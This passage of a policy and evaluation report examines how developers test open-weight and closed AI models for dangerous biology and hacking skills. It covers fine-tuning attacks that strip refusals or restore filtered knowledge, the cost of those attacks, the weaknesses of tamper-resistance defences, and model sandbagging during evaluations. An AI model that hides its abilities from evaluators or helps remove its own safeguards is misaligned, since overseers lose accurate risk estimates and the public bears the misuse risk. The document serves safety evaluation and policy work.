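The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle for a model of this size.

They think good training data may be an obstacle. The biology papers came from a project whose datasets and test questions together cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. But that figure includes writing thousands of expert questions, which an attacker could skip. An attacker might also rely less on hazardous data than this suggests. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training open-weight models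 on harmless answers from frontier models closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open-weight models and an unrestricted frontier model.

Technical skill is becoming less of an obstacle too. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a model can help an attacker with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly increases the resources an attack takes. AI agents can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the least experienced attackers probably benefit most.

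#### Where filtering helps and where it may not

Filtering training data appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, so it is a poor way to make refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that hazardous biology depends on particular facts found in a small share of documents, unlike a willingness to be abusive or to help with a crime.

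The benefit of filtering training data is less clear for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The details of the filter also matter, since OpenAI halved some biology datasets with no measurable effect on gpt-oss.

More recent experiments have tried to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and word fragments, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. This trend might not last, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. The researchers call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

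*DETER* (2026) adds a second step to filtering, in which training pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. In a model with 113 million parameters, the second step alone made the subject harder to restore by fine-tuning, but combining it with filtering did less damage to general ability relative to the protection it gave. The experiments used ordinary medical knowledge in place of dangerous knowledge, and the largest model had about 1 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has about a trillion, so the result may not carry over to models of that size.

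### Why surviving one attack proves little

A defence has to withstand every attack that someone might plausibly try, because an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues, for example, adjusted a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a weak fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After this attack, the model scored 0.07 for harmfulness with the adjusted defence and 0.56 with Booster's default settings. After a full-strength attack of the same general kind, it scored at least 0.82.

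A developer that ran only the weak attack could truthfully report that the safeguard still worked after fine-tuning. The attacks differed in how much training they used and how much of the data was harmful, and an attacker can easily change both.

Testing only the attack that is usually strongest can still miss the worst case. In *TamperBench*, one kind of attack did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, but other kinds did more damage to the remaining seven. Settings within a single kind of attack also matter. In the password-lock experiments by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of a skill protected by circuit-breaking, while the best tampering attack in the tests by Che and colleagues recovered 91% of the knowledge that circuit-breaking had suppressed. The models and tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about either number.

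Some attacks don't use fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models with defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that simpler, well-known attacks raised the share of successful harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker would need to teach the model harmful knowledge, but the model already had much of it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run a model on their own computers can change its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, so resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

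A failed defence is easier to interpret than a successful one. If one attack restores a dangerous skill without ruining the model, an attacker can do the same, even if defences hold against other attacks. The test still has to show that the restored skill is usable, so it is important to limit how much ability the model can lose in the attack.

### What a tamper-resistance test has to specify

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Researchers measure the attacker's effort in steps, tokens, compute or labour. There is no standard procedure, so two developers could both claim resistance to 1,000 steps and mean very different things.

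**Data.** The developer should state what data the attacker trains on, how much there is, and how closely it matches the dangerous skill. This may be the most important choice when the safeguard is filtering of the pretraining data, because the case for filtering rests on the missing material being hard to obtain. The developer should try data that a realistic attacker could collect, including harmless text from related fields, and explain which sources it left out. If it used a safe substitute for dangerous data, it should say so, because nobody yet knows how the effort of building a dangerous dataset relates to how well training on it works.

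**Steps and computing.** The number of steps means little without the number of examples in each. A thousand steps use 16,000 examples at 16 per step, but 128,000 at 128 per step. Tokens, chip-hours and estimated cost are easier to compare. The budget should also cover the search for good settings. If one run costs $25 and the attacker needs 40 runs to find them (illustrative figures), the attack costs $1,000.

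**Range of attacks.** A good test may not need many attacks. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked, and that similar attacks tended to succeed on the same models. A developer could therefore choose a few from each group of similar attacks and spend the rest of the budget tuning them. Adversarial fine-tuning behaved differently from the other attacks, so it should be included separately. The test should also combine attacks, since fine-tuning together with text in the prompt defeated every defence in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

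The same attacks could be useful for closed models. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, how well tampering worked on a model helped predict how vulnerable it was to prompt attacks that its safeguards' developers had not seen. Fine-tuning usually brought out more than the prompt attacks did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what a new jailbreak might achieve.

**Tasks.** Multiple-choice questions can reward test-taking skill instead of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to restore. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess. A usable test would include long answers and practical problems, as OpenAI's biology tests did, and let the model use a browser. It would also check general ability after each attack, to distinguish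 a restored skill from a broken model that complies with every request.

**A comparison model.** A number of tokens says little until the reader knows how many an unprotected model would need. *DETER* uses a measure of this kind, counting how much fine-tuning a protected model needs to match an unfiltered one on medical text. A general version would be:

resistance ratio = tokens the protected model needs to reach the target score ÷ tokens an unprotected model needs

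The target should be the developer's capability threshold, or the proxy score that stands for it. Suppose the threshold is 60, the filtered model reaches it after 400 million tokens, and an otherwise identical unfiltered model reaches it after 10 million (all invented numbers). The resistance ratio is 40, so the safeguard works. But if the filtered model were the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, 400 million tokens would cost only about $130 at the rental price assumed earlier, which would not stop many people unless the data were hard to get.

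The developer also needs to compare its model with the best available open-weight models after subjecting them all to the same attacks. If one of those models scores 62 without any fine-tuning, an attacker has no reason to break the filtered model. The new release then adds less risk, but its filter also protects the public very little until other developers use one too.

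## Published reports: which model versions developers and government institutes test

Few models go through tests this demanding before release. Testing a version that does not refuse looks fairly normal in the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's outside testers published in 2026. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task before testing it looks unusual, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is still the clearest example.

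### Two audits from 2025

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues compared what companies had disclosed about their 2024 models. OpenAI did best, because it gave scores for o1 both with and without mitigations. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models on weapons questions and reported whether those versions had crossed its thresholds, but gave no matching results for the released models. Google tested only the released version of Gemini 1.5 and noted that refusals had increased, without saying by how much.

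Meta published only one sentence about testing Llama 3.1 for weapons risks, and that sentence did not identify the version tested. In Meta's hacking tests, models supposedly "without guardrails" still refused requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba published only a brief evaluation of the released version of Qwen-2.

The audit also shows how much an outsider can test without a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues asked four released models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

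| Model | Accuracy on the harmless version | Compliance with the unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If the threshold for dangerous capability is 60% accuracy, o1 and GPT-4o are equally capable by that measure, but only o1's refusals might justify offering it through a company's servers. Bowen and colleagues add that, with this threshold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with open weights. This claim goes further than the evidence, since Claude scored only five points below the threshold and nobody had tried training it on chemistry.

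The other audit is a 2025 post by a former OpenAI employee, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. It reviewed companies' public reports and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a dangerous task. It found limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping that commitment. The post argued that every leading company should do this testing, and that companies unwilling or unable to do it should make intermediate improvements.

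One commenter, who had worked on early dangerous capability tests in 2022, found the post's chart of company practice helpful and rather sad. Colleagues agreed at the time that fine-tuning would be added eventually, and the commenter warned that the tests would be "worse than useless" without it. That is too strong in general, but fair when a developer justifies publishing a model's weights with a low score obtained without fine-tuning.

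### What has changed since

The table compares the 2024 models with more recent ones. "Not done" means the published account shows that a step was not taken. "Not stated" means the account does not show whether it was taken, and "not checked" means the entry is not a claim either way.

| Developer | 2024 models: tested without refusals? | Recent models: tested without refusals? | Fine-tuned on the dangerous task? | Did outside testers get a version without refusals? |
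|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (Claude 3 and 3.5) | Mythos 5.1, September 2026: yes for biology, chemistry and influence campaigns; not done for hacking. Mythos 5.2, November 2026: not checked | Mythos 5.1: not stated for biology; not done for hacking | Mythos 5.1: yes, for biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI | Yes (o1) | gpt-oss, August 2025: yes. GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: OpenAI's own tests not checked | gpt-oss: yes, for biology and hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra: not checked | GPT-6.2 Astra: yes, for biology |
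| Google | Not done (Gemini 1.5) | Gemini 4: not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not stated (Llama 3.1) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Not stated (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Moonshot AI | Not checked | Kimi K3, July 2026, government test: not stated | Government test: not stated | Not stated |

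The clearest change is in which model versions outside testers receive. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that government agencies and independent evaluators mostly tested released versions, possibly because companies gave them no other versions. By late 2026, outside experts were working with helpful-only versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models, and government testers were running American models with some safeguards switched off.

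OpenAI has also kept its commitment to task-specific testing at least once, with gpt-oss. But it was about to publish that model's weights, so we can't tell from that study whether OpenAI does the same for its closed models.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, dated 1 September, shows that a company can test several versions of one model in a single round.

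In biology and chemistry, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons, explaining that these tests were prone to refusals. It used the final model for two automated tests relevant to new weapons, which involve designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble.

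Readers cannot easily tell which model version produced a given score. Anthropic writes that "several scores" came from the helpful-only snapshot but does not mark which, and a summary earlier in the card attributes all the results to the final snapshot. The discrepancy looks like a drafting error, but it matters because readers need to know whether a low score reflects refusals.

The helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, but it doesn't report how often it happened, so the old complaint about undefined "low-refusal" models still partly applies.

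Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. It based this largely on red teamers' findings that the model rarely had new ideas, was overconfident and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. But most of the red teamers used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version. If so, the helpful-only test made the model look less dangerous than it is.

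Anthropic replies that it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. This is reasonable, but giving both versions the same harmless research tasks would show how much they differ. The earlier Anthropic Fellows project found side effects in other helpful-only Claude models, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to this one.

The choice of version matters less for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help a person with basic training make one, and higher scores from a fine-tuned version would not have changed that decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology troubleshooting test on which experts average 0.221.

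#### "Safeguards off" does not mean helpful-only

Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 itself with safeguards off, meaning without the separate classifiers. The model still had its refusal training, and in other tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models did. It could therefore have refused some of the hacking tasks, so readers need a count of refusals to interpret the scores.

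All the published hacking results came from Mythos 5.1 with its ordinary weights, so none came from a version trained specially for the tests. For biology, Anthropic describes the tools, time limits and snapshots it used but does not mention any such training.

Anthropic did use methods that take less work than fine-tuning to get more out of the model. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it ran one set of trials in which the software automatically prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. This addresses a fault that Wallace and colleagues saw in gpt-oss, which guessed when it should have kept working. In the RNA task, Anthropic also gave the model eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts and asked it to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports than without them. The 2025 post called for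 intermediate steps like these, though they are limited to what the model can learn from a prompt.

#### Influence campaigns

Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions to test whether a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. It reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of running one by itself, while the fully trained model refused the tasks.

The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 then scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was close to its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model's helpful-only version between the other two. Since all three scores come from versions with reduced safety training, the differences between them are less likely to reflect changes in how often Claude refuses.

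### What outside testers received

SecureBio, which had helped test the fine-tuned gpt-oss, gives an unusually clear account of the versions it received. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it describes testing the same underlying model in three kinds of configuration:

- with all the safeguards that users would face
- with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers off, but the model's own refusal training in place
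- "railfree", with neither

The railfree version is what this subject usually calls helpful-only, and OpenAI did not release it.

On a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, the railfree model scored 69.8% and refused no requests, while every version with full safeguards refused all of them. If a refusal counts as a failure, the refusal gap, H − R, is about 70 points. The railfree version of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.8%, so the new model was no better at this task.

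Testing the version in between exposed a problem that testing the other two would have missed. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduces the immediate danger but still gives the user a method. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

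Bowen and colleagues recommend comparing scores with and without mitigations. This case suggests that a developer that relies on several layers of protection should also test with each layer removed in turn. Otherwise a strong classifier can hide that the model behind it has stopped refusing, which matters once someone gets past the classifier or receives an exemption from it.

On the virology troubleshooting test that Anthropic also uses, by contrast, four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, so differences in refusal largely disappear. This is a cheap substitute for a helpful-only model, but it assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 60 right, for a corrected score of 70%. If it would have got only 16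 of the refused questions right, its true helpful-only score is 58%. (These numbers are invented.)

SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The published summary does not mention any fine-tuning. The 18 days between access and the final report were enough to run existing tests on several versions, and evidently to get a safeguard fixed, but assembling training data and running a serious fine-tuning study in that time would be much harder.

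METR had even less time to test Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Readers cannot tell from METR's findings, which Anthropic prints, whether the model had its refusal training. Refusal training would probably have made little difference, since models rarely refuse AI research tasks.

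Mythos 5.1 did strikingly well on a task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model, and METR thought Anthropic might have optimised its training for tasks of that kind. If so, the model's ordinary score already included part of the gain from task-specific fine-tuning. A developer could help outsiders judge this by disclosing which dangerous skills, or close stand-ins for them, its normal training covers.

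### The government assessment of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

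They ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure as much of the models' ability as possible. They do not describe fine-tuning any model or testing a version of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on its results in these tests.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June. The most severe result on the test is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

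The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Of its 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, GLM-5.2 11 and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

#### What the scores imply about a fine-tuned Kimi K3

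The one complete attack is the most useful result, because it sets a minimum. Anyone who downloads the weights can get at least that much from them, without any training. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

But with one success in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so an attacker might not get seven attempts against a real target.

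Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench is only limited evidence that the model cannot write attacks. If the 41 tasks were independent, a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. All the tasks also involve V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The 7% limit applies to Kimi K3 as the institutes ran it, not to a version trained to write attacks.

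The assessment does not measure F − H, the gain from such training. The closest evidence is from gpt-oss, which improved very little at hacking after training. A quick effort is therefore unlikely to close Kimi K3's gap with the best American models. However, gpt-oss was a weaker model. Kimi K3 gets much further into an attack, so reinforcement learning would have many more successes to reward.

The headline finding, that Kimi K3 is well behind the American frontier, is fairly useful for judging national competition. It is less useful for judging how dangerous the release is, because users can retrain Kimi K3 but not the closed American models. GLM-5.2 is a better comparison for marginal risk because people could already download it, and Kimi K3 clearly outperformed it. The institutes did not fine-tune either model, so training could widen or narrow the gap.

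The institutes had a practical reason to leave out fine-tuning at first. They published before the weights were due to be released, and Moonshot's hosting of the model had already limited them to a small selection of tests. The assessment as updated on 12 August, after the planned release date, still describes no fine-tuning. A follow-up on the public weights would have been the obvious next step, even if it came too late to influence Moonshot.

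### Why developers leave out task-specific fine-tuning

Anthropic's biology results, SecureBio's summary and the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI all leave out task-specific fine-tuning without explanation. Developers have given reasons for limiting related work, and critics have answered several of the likely reasons for leaving out fine-tuning.

A developer may think that fine-tuning a model for a test would not change its decision. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not fine-tuning gpt-oss on AI self-improvement. Anthropic makes a related argument about more capable models. Once a model has the safeguards required at a capability threshold, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether the model has crossed that threshold. It also skips some expensive studies, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the frontier.

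Both arguments are sound, but they leave out models between two thresholds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. Fine-tuning it on hacking could hardly change its cybersecurity rating. Its biology rating could still rise, so the gain from training could matter there, at least if thieves or customers might be able to train the model. The same is true of Mythos 5.1 and CB-2.

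Another argument is that a developer needs only one good reason to think a model is safe, so if the released model refuses reliably, it shouldn't matter what another version could do. Bowen and colleagues answer that tests should also help companies and governments prepare for when the refusals fail, and for the next model. A developer could accept this and still stop at helpful-only testing, because their answer is a reason to measure the hidden ability but doesn't establish how hard testers should try to increase it.

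Storing extra versions without safeguards also creates a security risk, and a leak of a version trained to be good at biological weapons would be worse than a leak of one that merely complies with requests. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this risk for helpful-only models. Developers could also delete the weights of fine-tuned models after testing, which would limit the exposure to a few weeks.

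A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the model is released, because people keep building better tools around it for months. The author largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either. This is a good answer, because testing a model the company has already trained requires no new training.

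The tests themselves may be a neglected obstacle to fine-tuning. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results are private, the model cannot have seen the answers, but splitting them into a training set and a test set would leave too few for either. Anthropic increasingly relies on exercises in which experts work with the model for hours, and these produce even less to train on.

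Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from one such exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below CB-2, but asks how high the numbers would have had to be to put it above, and doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

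Developers can address the shortage of data by training on a substitute, as OpenAI did with its altered laboratory protocols. The expert exercises could then be the final test, with some teams using the fine-tuned version and others the ordinary one. Comparing their results would show whether the training makes the model more helpful to people in practice, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

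## Written standards: what guidance, company policies and law ask for

Most written standards call for developers to try hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities but let them choose the method. The European Union's code of practice has the strictest wording, because companies that sign it commit to matching what real attackers could get out of a model. US federal guidance recommends fine-tuning by name but is voluntary. California's law mainly holds large developers to policies they write themselves.

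### Voluntary guidance

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a second draft of its misuse guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft recommends some version of all three proposed requirements. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

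It says developers should maximise a model's performance on test tasks by adjusting prompts, improving the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), fine-tuning the model, "or other means". If an attacker could put in more effort or resources than the testers did, developers should account for this when interpreting the results.

The draft also suggests ways to make up for a gap between a red team and real attackers. A developer can give its red team more access to the model than an attacker would have, or divide a complex task into parts. This is useful advice for a company that has two weeks to test a model that attackers may study for years. But nobody knows how much extra access makes up for a year of work, so a developer could claim to have closed the gap without having done so.

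The wording on refusals is weaker. Developers should "consider" testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. A model tested "without safeguards" is not necessarily a helpful-only model, as Anthropic's hacking tests of Mythos 5.1 showed.

For tamper resistance, the draft recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, from sending text to a company's servers to holding the weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. This is a cruder measure than a number of training steps, but it bears directly on the release decision. If the red team fails when it has to go through the company's servers but succeeds when it has the weights, the developer has a reason to host the model rather than publish it.

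One of the draft's recommendations could undercut the others. It lets developers use automated tests that take few resources to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and run more resource-intensive tests only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This works when the first test is much easier than the real task and the model makes a full attempt at it. A model that refuses, or that needs a little training to show a skill, could fail the first test and never be given the second.

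Guidance from evaluators is also advisory. METR wrote its elicitation guidelines for tests of how well models work autonomously, but considers substantial parts of its protocol applicable to other threats. It describes the protocol as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost. In work on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues compared four overviews of risk management, including one UK AISI published in 2025. All four at least partly cover tests of tampering, but as one option among several.

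### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from weapons and cyberattacks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other companies must show compliance in other ways. The European Commission could enforce the Act from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models or recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

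Appendix 3.2, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. At the least, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario they have identified. They must also match the tools and scaffolding the model is likely to have in normal use.

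Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives fine-tuning as an example in a list of methods introduced by "such as". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum required items, but the appendix doesn't use that word for its list of methods. A signatory could therefore leave out fine-tuning if its other methods brought out as much capability as the relevant attackers could. The glossary also defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a signatory can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

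Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Because of the condition "if it exists", a company that has never built a helpful-only model does not have to provide one.

Other parts of the code make it hard for a company to comply without something close to a helpful-only model, though the code never plainly tells it to make one. The glossary says that "model" generally covers the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, as well as the released one. Evaluators must have engineering support to find and fix refusals that lower the model's scores. And if the attackers in a scenario can get past refusals, a developer that tests only a model that refuses has not matched what they can do.

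The same access rules apply to the independent outside evaluators whom signatories must normally involve. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, which is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

Appendix 3.3 comes closest to requiring tamper-resistance tests. Signatories must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and the testing must be more thorough the more their case for accepting the risk depends on those safeguards. A developer that assumes its model's refusals will be removed, as Bowen and colleagues advise, would therefore have little to test under this clause, while one that relies on filtered training data would have a lot.

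The table compares the EU code with NIST's draft. The duties in the last column apply only to companies that have signed.

| Proposed requirement | NIST's draft | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test a helpful-only model | Recommends considering tests without safeguards | Duty to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate and if it exists |
| Fine-tune on the dangerous task | Recommended as one way to maximise performance | Duty to match what misuse actors could elicit, with fine-tuning as an example |
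| Measure tamper resistance | Recommends considering each level of access an attacker might have | Duty to test safeguards under attack, as far as the case for accepting the risk relies on them |

None of these appendices sets a separate testing procedure for open-weight models. But the code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's release strategy and how easily attackers can remove its guardrails, so publishing the weights should change the scenarios and therefore the tests.

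Publishing a model's weights should also make it harder to use the code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The exemption depends partly on scores from light benchmarks, which an open-weight model might easily match, but it also requires the developer to foresee no materially different risk scenario. If the earlier model was available only through a company's servers, an attacker retraining the new one at home is a different scenario.

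### What one clause means for two developers

Appendix 3.2 sets a duty to match misuse actors. Suppose two companies with equally capable models both identify the same attacker, a small group with basic biology training, some programming skill and $50,000 (an invented figure). One will offer its model only through its own servers, without fine-tuning, while the other will publish the weights.

The attacker can send the closed model any prompt, including jailbreaks, retry many times, split up a dangerous request and give the model tools. Testing a helpful-only model would cover the jailbreaks and split requests. The developer would also need to provide a browser and other likely tools, and allow several attempts at each task. The test doesn't need task-specific fine-tuning to match this attacker, because the attacker can't train the model.

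That could change if the company later opened a fine-tuning service, because the attacker could train the model through it. The company would then have to test what such training could achieve. The code also lists vulnerability to theft as a source of risk, so a company that can't rule out theft needs another scenario in which the thief retrains the model, probably with far more than $50,000.

The open-weight developer has to assume that the attacker will remove the refusals, which cost about $500 for Kimi K2.5, and spend the rest of the budget on making the model better at biology. To match this, the developer would need to do anti-refusal training, collect the kind of biology data the attacker could obtain, fine-tune the model on it and search for good training settings. It could skip the fine-tuning only if it had evidence that this would not help the attacker. If its case for release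 relied on filtered training data, then under Appendix 3.3 it should also try to restore the missing knowledge.

The difference could decide whether a model is released. In the earlier example with invented scores, the helpful-only model scored 50, the fine-tuned one scored 70 and the threshold was 60. The closed developer could comply with the clause and report 50, while the open-weight developer would have to report 70.

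However, each company writes its own scenarios. If the open-weight developer had assumed an attacker with $500, it could have stopped after removing the refusals and also reported 50. The code requires only in general terms that the scenarios be reasonable, and Appendix 3.2 sets no minimum budget.

### Company policies

OpenAI's policy has become clearer about refusals but less demanding about fine-tuning. In the 2023 version, OpenAI planned to fine-tune models for the particular misuse being tested. The 2025 version bases the testing effort on how much access attackers are expected to have, so OpenAI could now skip fine-tuning for a closed model that customers can't train.

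The narrower wording is easier to justify for human attackers than for sandbagging, which can happen regardless of who has access. The two possible responses to sandbagging in OpenAI's 2025 framework are to use an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly and 20 of its wrong answers look deliberate (again, invented numbers). Counting those 20 as correct would give an upper limit of 65, above a threshold of 60. This method works only if testers can recognise deliberate mistakes, and Cedar left no obvious ones in the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues.

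OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, two weeks after news of the rewrite.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since replaced, was more explicit. It called for testing models without harmlessness training because attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. It also listed fine-tuning among the resources a realistic attacker would have. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific, stating that the company aimed to equip models with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations.

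Meta's policy matters particularly because the company has a history of publishing model weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* (mid-2025) found that Meta's framework included no commitment to disclose results, and that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against the framework. Without such disclosure, outsiders can't tell which version of a model the company tested or how, even if the policy is demanding. The think tank also pointed out that, because there is no common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

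### Laws that rely on companies' own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, but the law doesn't require helpful-only testing or fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes broadly the same approach.

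A law of this kind can make a company's voluntary commitments legally binding. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely, because such commitments are easier to keep.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under the Californian law and a public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside this new document, and says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework contains the more specific promises to test a version that hardly refuses and to match the effort to attackers' access. The governance framework's sections on analysing and accepting risk commit OpenAI to state-of-the-art evaluations but don't mention helpful-only models or fine-tuning.

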